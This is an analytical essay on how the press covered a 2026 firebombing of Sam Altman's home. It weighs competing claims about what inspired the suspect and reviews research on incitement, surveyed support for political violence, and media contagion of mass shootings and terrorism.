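- Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels*, wrote in Fortune late on Tuesday morning that the home "was attacked twice in three days". Two paragraphs later, he said it was unclear whether the second pair had targeted Altman.

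None of the last three articles carries a correction about the gunfire. The Fortune one matters most because it used the supposed second attack as evidence of "an escalating pattern of violence". Its other evidence was the shooting at an Indianapolis councilman's home and an election in which a small town near St Louis voted out council members who had approved a data centre. Without the gunfire and the election, which wasn't violent, two incidents remain, in different cities and with different apparent grievances. They may be the start of a pattern, but they are much weaker evidence of one. The Post's story that day, which The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*, discussed the same fear of spreading violence without mentioning the gunfire.

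The booking and OpenAI's denial together make coincidence the more likely explanation. Altman's security team had the footage, and OpenAI had good reason to take a threat to him seriously. But an unnamed spokesperson's denial isn't proof, and police never said publicly where the shot was aimed.

Fox and Engadget both wrote that the pair had been "charged" with negligent discharge. Police book people, but the district attorney decides whether to charge them, and none of these stories reports her decision. Maxwell's June article on the firebombing investigation doesn't mention the pair. Their names are still online under headlines about shooting at Sam Altman's house, in stories that don't report how the case ended.

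### One affidavit, many stories

Reporting on the firebombing itself had a firmer basis, but much of it relied on Villalobos's affidavit. She disclosed that she had included only the facts needed to establish probable cause, the standard for an arrest warrant, and had given the substance of what people said, not their exact words. Gizmodo was unusual in warning readers that the account of the threat at OpenAI's headquarters was apparently a summary by security staff, and that it could not verify the contents of the document police found on the suspect.

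That document is the main public evidence of motive. According to the affidavit, the suspect wrote about his opposition to AI and the risk of human extinction, claimed to have killed or tried to kill Altman, and listed executives and investors with their addresses. If the description is accurate, prosecutors had good reason to say that he attacked Altman because of AI. But an agent seeking a warrant doesn't need to discuss a suspect's mental health, and Villalobos didn't. Any story based on her affidavit would therefore report a political motive and leave out mental illness, regardless of which mattered more.

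Some outlets attributed details to the affidavit that weren't in it. Quiroz-Gutierrez put "manifesto" in quotation marks and cited the complaint, which never uses the word, though Jenkins had used it at the news conference. The Next Web reported how "investigators described" the suspect's posts on the newsletter site Substack. The affidavit doesn't mention Substack, and when a reporter asked the FBI's Matt Cobo about the account on Monday, he said investigators still had work to do on that material. The Post more carefully wrote of an account "using" the suspect's name.

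Some reports also confused the charges. Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026) opened by saying that local and federal prosecutors had filed attempted murder and other charges, though only the district attorney had charged attempted murder. Engadget's update said the suspect had been charged with murder, although nobody was hurt.

A subtler problem is how AP and others reported the federal charge of possessing an unregistered firearm. They listed it without explanation, and most readers would take it to mean a gun. In the statute that Villalobos cites, "firearm" includes incendiary devices, and her affidavit describes no gun. State prosecutors say the suspect brought a gun from Texas, and Maxwell reported that a hotel housekeeper later found a firearm in a room registered to him. But the federal charge doesn't depend on a gun, and reporters could have explained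 this in half a sentence.

News reports also omitted a condition that the US attorney, Craig Missakian, had attached to the phrase "domestic terrorism". The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) quotes him as saying that officials would treat the case that way "if the evidence shows" that the suspect meant to change public policy or coerce officials. In Rodriguez's AP story, the quotation begins at "We will treat this as an act of domestic terrorism". The rest of the wording differs slightly from the release, so Missakian may have dropped the condition himself at the news conference, but the written statement was available the day before. Bloomberg's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) then presented the conditional promise as already under way, reporting that the attack "was being treated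 as" domestic terrorism, although neither federal charge is a terrorism charge.

AP reported on 14 April, and again on 5 May, that the suspect reached OpenAI's headquarters less than an hour after the attack on the house. Going by the times in the affidavit, filed on 13 April, the gap was about 83 minutes. KTVU put the first attack at about 4 am, which would fit AP's version, so the mistake may have come from a rough time given by police. The error is small, but reusing paragraphs from earlier stories would preserve a serious one in the same way.

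### Names, photographs and an address

The Justice Department's press release was less careful than much of the journalism. Its first sentence states as fact that the suspect threw the firebomb, and the captions under the surveillance stills identify him by name. It mentions that he is presumed innocent near the end. Lozano and Oyekanmi, describing the same images for AP, wrote of a person the FBI "alleges" is the suspect.

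AP also described his orange jail clothes and dishevelled hair, and Newsday illustrated the May story with a photograph of him in court three weeks earlier. He wore jail clothes because he was being held awaiting trial, but a photograph like that can easily make a defendant look guilty.

AP, KTVU, Bloomberg, Gizmodo and the Justice Department all quoted threatening lines from the document, which made the lines easy to copy. The suspect had apparently emailed a version to people at his former college on the day of the attack, so he probably wanted readers. ABC7's July report didn't quote the document. It attributed to prosecutors the claims that he had written about opposing AI companies and was carrying a list of executives' names and addresses. That was enough for viewers to understand the charges, and it didn't give him a platform. This comparison doesn't show whether such restraint, or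 withholding a suspect's name, prevents later attacks.

The most careless decision was to publish details about Altman's home that could endanger him. In an article about two supposed attacks on the home, The Next Web printed the street numbers of his properties. Fox ran two photographs of the house. Altman's address may have been easy to find already, but police had avoided identifying the residence on Sunday, and prosecutors were citing a list of executives' addresses as evidence that the suspect was dangerous. Naming the neighbourhood would have been enough for readers to understand either story.

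### Belief and illness

AP's profile of the suspect on Monday opened with his opposition to AI, while its story on Tuesday opened with his mental health crisis. His lawyer had begun to speak overnight, but no new facts about his state of mind had emerged. Readers who followed the news on only one of those days got only one of the two explanations.

The lawyers presented mental illness and a sense of mission as competing explanations for the attack. Jenkins said there was no evidence of mental illness and that she saw "somebody who understood what he believed his mission to be", according to Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. Ward said prosecutors were exploiting a vulnerable young man's illness to win a billionaire's support. The accused man's parents said in a statement that he had recently been suffering from a mental illness and that they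 had been trying to get him effective treatment.

Headlines took sides in small ways. Bloomberg's headline called the suspect "Sam Altman Attacker" without qualification but attributed the mental health crisis to the defence. It thus presented the accusation as fact and the illness as a claim, though neither had been proven. Fox's headline, *Suspect in Sam Altman Molotov cocktail plot cries meltdown, not attempted murder*, was openly scornful. Price (2026) gave Ward's argument fairly enough in the article, but readers had already seen it mocked as "cries meltdown".

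The two explanations are compatible. A person can be psychotic and also hold a belief that many healthy people share, and the illness may affect what he thinks the belief requires of him. Even Ward made the belief part of her client's story, while denying that it led to violence. In May she said he had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the danger of AI. Trevisan's evidence of weeks of planning counts against a sudden impulse, but people with delusions can plan too. Judge Kenneth Wine did not choose between the explanations when he refused to release the suspect. He said the man might be seriously mentally ill, but his own duty was to protect the public.

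Ward mentioned a history of autism along with mental illness, and several outlets repeated the two together. Autism is a developmental condition, not a mental illness, and nobody in the case, including the defence, has explained what it has to do with the attack. Reporters who mention autism without saying so risk suggesting a link.

More evidence has appeared since April, though most of it comes from the defence. Ward told the court in May that her client had started seeing a psychiatrist in February, two months before the attack, and had more than one diagnosis. In July she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis during the attack and was now receiving treatment. It should be possible to verify the psychiatric visits, which would show that his lawyers didn't invent the illness after his arrest, but not what he intended on 10 April. Trevisan complained that the defence had blacked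 out most of a doctor's report before handing it over, and Ward replied that prosecutors weren't entitled to more until 30 days before trial.

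## The New Yorker profile and the dispute over who inspired the attack

Officials, executives and columnists disagreed about whose words had influenced the suspect. Altman pointed to a New Yorker article, "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?", published on 6 April 2026, four days before the firebombing. It was written by Andrew Marantz and Ronan Farrow, who is best known for his reporting on Harvey Weinstein.

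### What the profile alleged

The article ran to 16,000 words. In *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, a podcast for the legal site Lawfare, Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) discussed the article's reporting on possible fraud, OpenAI's handling of safety, and national security, including Altman's dealings in the Gulf. The underlying question in all three was whether Altman tells the truth. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) described memos in which OpenAI staff had recorded "alleged deceptions and manipulations". Some board members took the memos as proof that nobody should trust him with a technology this important. The board had fired him in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid", as IBTimes UK recalled, but he returned within days.

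Farrow and Marantz spoke to more than 100 people with first-hand knowledge of how Altman did business. Most called him power-hungry and manipulative, and a few defended him, according to Mother Jones (2026). Many of the critics were anonymous, so readers can't judge their motives. Two of the people behind the memos, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, now run companies that compete with OpenAI. But they compiled the memos while they still worked there, so commercial rivalry is a poor explanation for what they wrote. The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* reported that many of the most critical details came from Altman's own conversations with the reporters, including an admission that his "vibes" didn't match traditional thinking on AI safety.

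Summaries made the profile sound harsher. Mother Jones wrote that it described Altman as having a "sociopathic lack of concern" for consequences. *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (Wright, 2026) quotes the fuller phrase, "almost a sociopathic lack of concern", and attributes it to a former board member.

### "Incendiary"

Altman published a blog post on Friday, hours after the attack, with a photograph of his husband and their small child. He wrote that there had been "an incendiary article about me a few days ago". He said someone had warned him on Thursday that it came at a time of great anxiety about AI and made things more dangerous for him. He had brushed this off, but now thought he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives". TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quoted the passage at length.

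He did not write that the suspect had read the article. The Decoder went further than he had, reporting that he believed the attack was tied to the profile and that the article had "allegedly triggered the attack". Mother Jones fairly accused him of an "unsubstantiated implication", since he offered no evidence and police had not announced a motive. Mother Jones also argued that his call to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" showed that he thought such investigations were intentionally dishonest. But his post was about a firebomb, so "tactics" more naturally refers to attacks of that kind.

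Feiner reports in *The attacks on Sam Altman are a warning for the AI world* that after a critic challenged him on X, Altman replied, "That was a bad word choice and i wish i hadn't used it", and blamed a "tough day". Anyone writing in the middle of the night after an attack on his family's home deserves some latitude, and he took the word back quickly. But even without the word "incendiary", the obvious reading of the passage is still that the article had put him in danger.

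Altman also used the post to answer the profile, apologising for avoiding conflict and for mishandling the earlier dispute with his board. Because the post also discussed the attack, it was awkward to criticise his answer without seeming callous. Casey Newton, in Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, was "tempted to leave it there" because Altman was writing after a traumatic event, but criticised the post anyway. *Sam Altman profile misses the mark* (2026), a blog post, shows the attack changing what another writer chose to publish. He had drafted a complaint that the profile contained very little new, then scrapped it. After reading Altman's post, he published the complaint and added that the rhetoric around AI was too extreme.

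### Blaming the press

One can reasonably argue that the profile was dangerous. It told readers that Altman, whom many colleagues considered dishonest, might control humanity's future. A reader who already expected AI to kill everyone could conclude that persuading him was hopeless. The article also named one person, whereas most writing about AI risk is about companies or "the industry".

The suspect's movements make it unlikely that the profile prompted his trip. According to Maxwell, he checked into a San Francisco hotel on 6 April, the day the profile came out. He lived in Texas, so to have made the trip because of the article, he would have had to read it, decide and travel within a day. Prosecutors also say he had been planning for weeks. He could still have read it during the next four days, and it could have hardened his resolve, but nobody has produced evidence that he did.

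His known concerns don't match the article either. In a late January interview with Longview Investigations, which makes a podcast about AI, he said that advanced AI would probably end the human race. The podcast's reporters had found him through his question about violence on Stop AI's forum, and in a private message he had seemed to express interest in killing technology executives. All this happened more than two months before The New Yorker published anything about Altman's honesty. Police also reportedly found a list of several executives and investors on him, which suggests that his grievance wasn't about one man's character.

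A broader complaint against the press is that it made extinction warnings famous. Garry's List's *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail* argued that mainstream outlets put the people making these warnings on front pages because "apocalyptic rhetoric generates clicks". Time and others did run such front pages, but existential risks appeared in only about 7% of the articles on AI harms that Allaham and colleagues counted from 2022 to 2024. According to Longview, the suspect said he spent his childhood on YouTube and found the advocates' videos there. News coverage may have helped those advocates become well known enough for him to find, but that is a much less direct link than a front page leading to the attack.

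### Blaming safety advocates

On the Sunday after the attack, Sriram Krishnan, a technology investor who advised the White House on AI, wrote that "doomers" should examine "what they have helped incite". In the full post, which Feiner quoted, he added that condemning the violence and calling it irrational was not enough. He called the attack "the logical outcome" of the idea that building advanced AI will kill everyone, slightly misquoting the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

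This accusation fits what is known about the suspect's influences better than the others do. He told Longview that he became interested in AI through the arguments of people like Yudkowsky, Max Tegmark and Connor Leahy, three prominent advocates of stopping or slowing its development. He thought their opponents mostly had no good answers. The timing also fits, since he had joined PauseAI's server about two years before the attack. Wright reported that Nirit Weiss-Blatt read some of the suspect's chat messages and saw "a long radicalization process" shaped by talk of existential risk.

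But Krishnan claimed more than influence when he called the attack a *logical* outcome. To get from the book to a firebomb, a reader has to accept three claims:

1. Companies like OpenAI are likely to cause human extinction.
2. Attacking an executive would make extinction less likely.
3. An individual may use violence for that purpose.

The advocates argue for enforcing a law. Yudkowsky has argued publicly against individual violence, and since 2023 he has distinguished it from enforcing a law. Someone can therefore believe everything in the book about AI and have no reason to attack anyone.

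When a journalist asked Yudkowsky why he didn't attack data centres himself, he answered that it wouldn't stop AI. Garry's List complained that he hadn't said violence is wrong. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, thezvi wrote that people in the safety community dwell on the practical argument because the moral one is obvious and almost everybody accepts it. That explains the habit, but the January interview suggests it is risky. When the interviewer asked the suspect whether someone should kill Altman, he said no, because one person wouldn't make much difference. He declined to comment when asked whether people should use any means necessary to prevent extinction. If those answers were sincere, a practical judgement was restraining him, and he could change his mind about it. Advocates who want to discourage violence should probably give the moral reason too, even if it seems obvious.

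PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) called attempts to discredit the movement "as opportunistic as it is wrong". It argued that without organised, peaceful groups, isolated and desperate people would have nobody urging restraint. The argument is plausible, but any such group would make it. The suspect's history only partly supports it. PauseAI's moderators did urge restraint, warning him over one ambiguous message, but he is still accused of the attack. The statement also disclosed that a moderator began deleting his messages after the attack, as the group normally does when it bans someone, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them. A group trying to hide its connection to him would be unlikely to disclose this.

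Agustín Covarrubias, who co-directs Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, took a position between Krishnan's and PauseAI's. He told the Washington Post, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that blaming the safety community was inappropriate, but that people could misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action. Preventing radicalisation, he said, therefore had to be "an active, ongoing effort". thezvi likewise wrote that some people who worry about AI needed to address their rhetoric, because a rare few were "at least flirting with the line".

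### Blaming AI executives

Krishnan's critics on X replied that AI executives also predict disaster, and Newton collected examples. In 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He, Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and Elon Musk said in 2014 that building AI was "summoning the demon". Newton, who disclosed in his column that his fiancé works at Anthropic, concluded that the public's disdain for AI "was not invented by journalists". The New Yorker's Kyle Chayka, whom Malik quoted with approval, also blamed Altman. Altman had once said that AI would most likely end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

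This is a strong charge of inconsistency against anyone who spent years warning of extinction and then asked others to calm down, but it is a weaker explanation of the attack. The executives' warnings were early enough and of the right kind to have influenced the suspect, but he named advocates as the people who had convinced him. The executives could still have influenced him indirectly, since an advocate's forecast is more believable when the head of the company agrees with it, but nobody has reported that he reasoned this way.

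Newton also thought that people who believe they can control AI through votes and laws are much less likely to turn violent, yet OpenAI had lobbied against regulation in California and Europe. It also backed an Illinois bill that would limit its liability for serious harm. Wright pointed to the $50 million that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given to a political fund that opposes AI regulation. He thought a sense that the wealthy were shutting warnings about AI out of politics could explain the attack as well as Yudkowsky's writing could. But the suspect reportedly talked about Yudkowsky's arguments, and nothing published so far shows him talking about lobbying or campaign donations. Wright's point may hold for angry people in general, but he called his account of the suspect's motives speculation.

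OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, blamed both sides to some extent, but some coverage missed this. He told the San Francisco Standard that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that ideas have consequences. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* made the same accusation against executives who had told Congress how frightening AI was, and Malik thought Lehane had put the blame "squarely" on doomers. But Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'*, led with Lehane's criticism of the industry, so people who read only one of these articles would disagree about whom he had criticised.

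Researchers on extremism have also objected to different things that executives say. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, blamed predictions of doom, many of them from the industry. She argued that people who think the end is near will tolerate more risk and more extreme action, and she compared this with the apocalyptic ideas of the Islamic State. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies terrorism at the Royal Military College of Canada, blamed "AI evangelism", meaning executives' promises that AI will change everything whether people like it or not. He thinks these promises make vulnerable people desperate, The National reported. If he is right, an executive who replaced warnings of extinction with cheerful predictions of mass automation might make matters worse.

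Abrams cited a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. She meant it to show how common apocalyptic thinking is. But that is roughly 100 million adults, and very few of them attack anyone, so such thinking predicts little by itself. She also treated the cause of the firebombing as settled, writing that the suspect's fear of extinction "later led him to attack", although no court has found that he carried out the attack or determined a motive.

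### Blaming only the attacker

The simplest answer is that nobody's words are to blame. Millions of people have heard that AI might kill everyone, and almost none of them did what this suspect is accused of, so the difference must be something about him. His lawyer, Diamond Ward, said he was suffering from acute psychosis. In July, according to ABC7 San Francisco, she accused the district attorney of a "false narrative and oversimplification" and called her client a young man "who got lost".

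Longview's interviewer found the suspect "earnest" and "cogent" in January. The interviewer was not a clinician, and according to his lawyer, the suspect began seeing a psychiatrist the following month, so the interview is weak evidence of his state of mind in April. But it suggests that he held his views about extinction before the crisis his lawyers describe, or at least before that crisis was obvious to a stranger.

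People who say that only the attacker is responsible may mean that he alone deserves blame, or that nothing he heard influenced him. Most people would accept the first claim if he was sane and guilty. The second is hard to reconcile with his own account of who persuaded him, even if he was psychotic, since illness and belief can act together. Psychosis would, however, weaken the claim that he alone deserves blame, because a man in acute psychosis may not be fully responsible for what he does. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins charged him with attempted murder but, at the same news conference, also asked the country to reflect on "the often incendiary rhetoric" about AI.

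### Incitement, responsibility and stochastic terrorism

Krishnan's word "incite" has a narrow meaning in American law. In Brandenburg v. Ohio (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had talked of possible revenge against the government at a rally filmed by a television crew. The court held that a state may punish someone for advocating violence only if the speaker intends to produce "imminent lawless action" and is likely to succeed. Four years later, in Hess v. Indiana, it ruled that calling for illegal action at some indefinite future time doesn't meet that test.

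Nothing that anyone blamed for this attack comes close to the legal definition of incitement. The New Yorker profile, the book and the executives' warnings didn't call for an attack, and the suspect would have had days or years to think after encountering them. Krishnan presumably used "incite" loosely, but a reporter who quotes the word without comment in a story about criminal charges may leave readers thinking that advocates are suspected of a crime too.

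Speech can be legal and still be reckless. Wright thinks a speaker isn't morally responsible for a listener's act that the speaker neither supports nor meant to encourage. He adds that some legal speech still makes terrible acts more likely, and that working out which kinds do can help conscientious people choose their words. His first claim seems too generous to speakers. We blame a driver who didn't mean to hit anyone if he could have foreseen the danger and easily avoided it. Similarly, a writer who publishes an angry article about someone has no good reason to include that person's home address.

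If Yudkowsky is right about extinction, keeping quiet would be far worse than accepting the small risk that a listener turns violent. If he is wrong, little justifies taking that risk. Whether he should tone down his claims therefore depends largely on whether they are true. Without settling that question, advocates can still say clearly which laws they want, reject private violence on moral grounds, and avoid portraying individual employees as murderers. Krishnan dismissed condemnations as insufficient but didn't say what would have been enough.

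Stochastic terrorism is a more ambitious attempt to connect speech to violence. An anonymous blogger popularised the term in 2011 for the use of mass media to provoke attacks that are statistically predictable, even though nobody can predict who will act or when. Molly Amman and J. Reid Meloy, who work on threat assessment, developed the idea in *Stochastic Terrorism* (2021), which describes a process in which a public figure's hostile language about a target eventually moves a listener to attack it.

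There is some truth in the idea of stochastic terrorism when an audience is large, but it makes blaming speakers too easy. Suppose ten million people hear a warning, and each then has a one in ten million chance of attacking someone. The chance of at least one attack is about 63%. If each person's chance would have been one in twelve million without the warning, the chance of an attack would still have been about 57%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the predictability of an attack isn't evidence that the speech caused it. A critic has to show that the speech raised the risk, and by how much. Without that requirement, the label "stochastic terrorist" would fit almost anyone with a large audience and a violent fan, including Altman.

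The label also fits some of this speech badly, because writers usually apply it to speakers who demonise a person or group. The New Yorker did portray one man very unfavourably, but it relied on documents and interviews that readers could weigh. Most extinction warnings are about a technology, though they come closer to the pattern when an advocate accuses particular employees of knowingly trying to kill everyone's children.

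### Experiments on rhetoric and support for violence

Critics of rhetoric usually have to assume that people would approve of violence less if they had heard something else, but experiments can test this. In *Fueling the Fire* (2014), the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe gave Americans short political messages that differed only in a few words. Some people read mildly violent metaphors such as "fight", while others read neutral equivalents. He then asked about violence against politicians, for example whether the worst of them should get a brick through the window.

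The metaphors increased support for violence among people with aggressive personalities, especially young adults, but not among participants in general. This complicates both sides' arguments, because a message can leave the average listener unmoved and still affect the few people who are a cause for concern. But "AI may kill everyone" is a prediction, not a violent metaphor, so Kalmoe's result applies more directly to talk of a "war" on AI companies. He also measured opinions rather than behavior, and very few people who approve of violence commit it.

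Surveys can greatly exaggerate how many people approve of violence. In *Current research overstates American support for political violence* (2022), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and colleagues noted that published estimates of support ranged from 8% to 40%. They ran four survey experiments with 4,904 people, describing specific acts of violence instead of asking about "violence" in general, and checking whether participants had paid attention. Their median estimate was 2.9%, compared with 18.5% for the earlier estimates. Nearly all participants wanted the attackers charged.

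Careless answers inflate measured support for violence because true support is so low. Suppose 10% of participants click at random on a five-point scale and the top two points count as support. The random answers alone add four percentage points. If 2% of the attentive participants support violence, measured support will be 5.8%, nearly three times the true rate among attentive participants.

The same problem affects stories about AI. *Online response to the attack on Sam Altman's house* (Roytburg, 2026) reported a "generational divide" based on Instagram and TikTok comments that cheered the attack. Commenters aren't a representative sample, and the article didn't establish how old these ones were. It also cited a Gallup poll in which about a third of young Americans said AI made them angry. The poll is a good measure of anger at AI, but not of support for firebombing. The article's own expert,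 Alex Hanna, warned against grouping angry consumers with people who fear extinction.

Mistakes like this could do harm, because what people believe about the other side affects what they will accept from their own. Researchers call such beliefs *metaperceptions*. In *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans' support for partisan violence* (2022), Joseph Mernyk, Sophia Pink and colleagues studied 4,741 Americans before and after the 2020 election and the attack on the Capitol. Democrats and Republicans both overestimated the other party's support for violence and willingness to use it by 245% to 442%, which means their guesses were about three and a half to five and a half times the actual levels.

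The team then told some participants the true figures. This reduced their own support for violence by 34% in one experiment and their willingness to take part in it by 44% in another. In the second experiment, support was still lower about a month later. These are relative reductions from low starting points, so few people changed from supporting violence to opposing it. Careless answers are a smaller worry here than in Westwood's surveys, because random clicking should affect both groups about equally.

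Later work offers some support for the approach. In a 2024 study in Science, Jan Voelkel and colleagues tested 25 short treatments on 32,059 Americans. Correcting false beliefs about the other party was one of the most effective ways to reduce support for undemocratic practices, an attitude related to support for violence but distinct from it. Derek Holliday, Yphtach Lelkes and Westwood found in 2024 that Republicans became less supportive of partisan violence after a gunman shot at Donald Trump that July, although many commentators had feared the opposite.

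All of this research is about political parties, whose members have strong loyalties and know who their rivals are. No comparable experiment seems to have tested stories about AI. If the results carry over, a headline about a violent anti-AI movement could make people in the industry greatly overestimate how many of their critics want them dead, and make them more willing to accept harsh treatment of those critics. The best correction would be a figure for how many people in the movement approve of violence, from a survey that describes specific acts and screens out careless answers. Nobody seems to have published one. Until someone does, a reporter can at least mention, as Goldman did, that both PauseAI and Stop AI condemned the attack, and put this near the top of the story.

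## Whether news of violence leads to more violence

After the attack on Sam Altman's home, people argued over whose words had inspired the suspect. They also worried that someone would read about the attack and try the same thing. Within days, Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* reported increased fears of copycats. There have been too few attacks on AI executives to test directly whether coverage leads to more of them, but researchers have had far more cases to study in mass shootings, terrorism and suicide.

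### Measuring contagion

If violence is contagious, attacks should bunch together in time more than they would by chance. Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015), in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, looked for this with a self-exciting model, in which every event temporarily makes another more likely. Seismologists use similar models for aftershocks. The expected number of events per day is a background rate plus a fading contribution from each past event:

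λ(t) = μ(t) + n × Σ (1/T) × e^(−(t − tᵢ)/T)

Here λ(t) is the expected rate of events at time t, and μ(t) is the background rate of events that would have happened anyway. The sum runs over all earlier events, which happened at times tᵢ. Each event directly triggers an average of n further events, after an average delay of T.

Towers and colleagues took data on mass killings, in which at least four people were killed, from a USA Today list covering 2006 to 2013. Their data on school shootings from 1998 to 2013, and on less deadly mass shootings, came from the Brady Campaign, a gun control group. The team set the background rate to follow a running average of the data, so that a slow rise over several years would not be mistaken for contagion.

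| Events | Number | Triggered directly by each event (95% interval) | Average delay in days (95% interval) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass killings with firearms | 176 | 0.30 (0.12–0.56) | 13 (4–47) | 0.002 |
| Mass killings without firearms | 56 | 0.23 (0.04–0.64) | 12 (3–90) | 0.037 |
| School shootings | 188 | 0.22 (0.10–0.42) | 13 (5–53) | under 0.001 |
| Mass shootings with at most three deaths | 373 | 0.28 (0.00–0.62) | 38 (0–90) | 0.18 |

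According to the first row, each mass killing with a gun directly triggered another 0.3 on average. Those can trigger others, so the whole chain averages 1 + 0.3 + 0.3² + … = 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.43 mass killings including the first. For school shootings it is 1/(1 − 0.22), or about 1.28. The uncertainty is large, since the two ends of the interval for mass killings with guns give chains of 1.14 and 2.27.

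The 13 days for which a killing is said to be contagious are the average delay between a killing and one it triggers, and in the model more than a third of the triggered killings come later. The added risk on any one day is small. Mass killings with guns happened about every 12.5 days, or 0.08 per day, and the model adds roughly 0.02 to that rate on the day after one.

Towers and colleagues found no significant contagion among shootings with at most three deaths. They suggested that these shootings cause less of a sensation because they are so common, which would fit the idea that news coverage spreads the violence. But the finding is poor evidence that less publicised shootings are less contagious. The estimate for them, 0.28, is almost the same as the 0.30 for mass killings with guns, and the data weren't good enough to distinguish 0.28 from zero.

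### Other reasons for clusters

The team started from the hypothesis that media attention plants ideas in vulnerable people, but their model contains no measure of news. They acknowledge that it tests for contagion "by whatever means". A killer might have heard about the previous killing from a friend or an online forum. Two killers might also have reacted to the same national event without knowing about each other.

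One result points towards national news as a cause. Killings that happened close together in time were no closer geographically than other killings. If rumour or local grief had spread the violence, the killings would probably have clustered in neighbouring areas. But a shared national cause, such as a bitter election, would produce the same pattern as national news.

The lists can also create false clusters. The Brady Campaign compiled its list of school shootings from media reports. If newsrooms spend a few weeks after a terrible shooting reporting minor school incidents they would normally ignore, those incidents enter the list, and the model detects a burst of shootings when only the reporting has increased. Towers and colleagues conceded that such biases might explain their results, and asked for an official federal database.

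In 2017 Adam Lankford and Sara Tomek questioned whether there was any unusual clustering to explain, arguing that the gaps between the same USA Today killings were consistent with chance. *Detecting the contagion effect in mass killings*, a reply published the following year, defended the contagion model. The two models predict much the same share of killings within 14 days of the previous one, so that share alone can't distinguish them. They differ in the first few days after a killing, when there were more new killings than chance predicts. The contagion model scored 260.8 and the chance model 272.3 on a standard measure of fit that penalises complexity, where lower is better. This difference clearly favours the contagion model on this dataset, but it comes from the same 232 events.

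Douglas King and Sheldon Jacobson studied American mass killings from 2006 to 2016 in *Random Acts of Violence?* (2017). They found that the killings happened at a steady rate and their timing looked largely random, with little sign that one made the next more likely. With only a few hundred events, reasonable choices about which years and killings to include can change the result.

### Isolating the effect of coverage

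Comparing the amount of coverage with the number of later attacks doesn't show whether coverage leads to violence, because both can have the same cause. The Global Coalition's *Does media attention encourage terrorism and facilitate recruitment?* gives the example of al-Qaeda announcing new attacks. Journalists then write more about the group and the attacks follow, but the group would have carried them out anyway.

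Economists get around this by using an *instrument*, something that changes the amount of coverage but has nothing to do with the attackers. *The effect of media attention on terrorism* (Jetter, 2017) uses natural disasters in the United States. When a hurricane hits Florida, the New York Times has less room to cover a bombing in Pakistan, but the hurricane gives attackers in Pakistan no reason to stop. If Pakistan then has fewer attacks than usual, the reduced coverage is a plausible cause.

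Michael Jetter studied 61,132 attack days in 201 countries and estimated that one additional article led to 1.4 more attacks in the same country over the following week, with three casualties on average. He thought it unlikely that coverage only changed the timing of attacks that groups had already planned.

This is much better evidence about news than a cluster of dates. The method fails if American disasters affect foreign attacks in some other way, such as by distracting the American government, but that seems a fairly minor risk. Applying the estimate elsewhere is riskier. Militants in Pakistan probably don't read the New York Times, so its articles must partly be a proxy for attention from the world's media. The estimate also comes from stories that a hurricane could push out of the paper, which wouldn't include a front-page assassination. And terrorist groups want publicity and may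 have people and weapons ready, so they can respond within a week, while a lone man with a grievance against an AI company has to prepare an attack by himself.

Jetter and his colleague Jay Walker used a similar method to study shootings in the United States in *The Effect of Media Coverage on Mass Shootings* (2018). Their instrument was the number of people killed in disasters around the world, which reduced the time that ABC's evening news spent on shootings. They found that coverage between January 2013 and June 2016 raised the number of mass shootings for four to ten days. They estimated that coverage at its average level caused about three mass shootings in the following week, more than half of all those in their data.

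That figure depends on counting mass shootings broadly. The published version, *News coverage and mass shootings in the US* (Jetter and Walker, 2022), used a stricter list for 2006 to 2017 and still found an effect. The economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2022) points out that only 265 of the 4,383 days in that period had a mass shooting, and nine of those had two. That is about one shooting every 16 days, so coverage can't have been causing three a week by that definition.

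Jetter and Walker interpret their results as evidence that people imitate a specific act, rather than feeling a general urge to kill. If news of shootings simply made people think about killing, murders in general should also have increased, but they didn't. Mass shootings were more likely after the anniversaries of the deadliest past massacres. The anniversary result is suggestive, but some would-be killers know those dates without being reminded by the news.

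James Alan Fox and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *The Contagion of Mass Shootings* (2021). They modelled mass public shootings and news coverage together, allowing each to trigger the other. They found that shootings led to coverage, but found little sign that coverage led to more shootings. Mass public shootings are a narrower category than mass killings, many of which are of relatives at home. Because they are rarer, a modest effect is also harder to detect.

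There is decent evidence that news coverage encourages further attacks by organised terrorists, but the evidence about mass shooters is conflicting. Fox's study is a good reason not to quote Jetter and Walker's numbers as settled, but it doesn't show that the effect is zero. If each shooting led to an average of 0.1 more, that would matter to the victims but be almost impossible to detect in data of this size.

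### Why the suicide evidence is stronger

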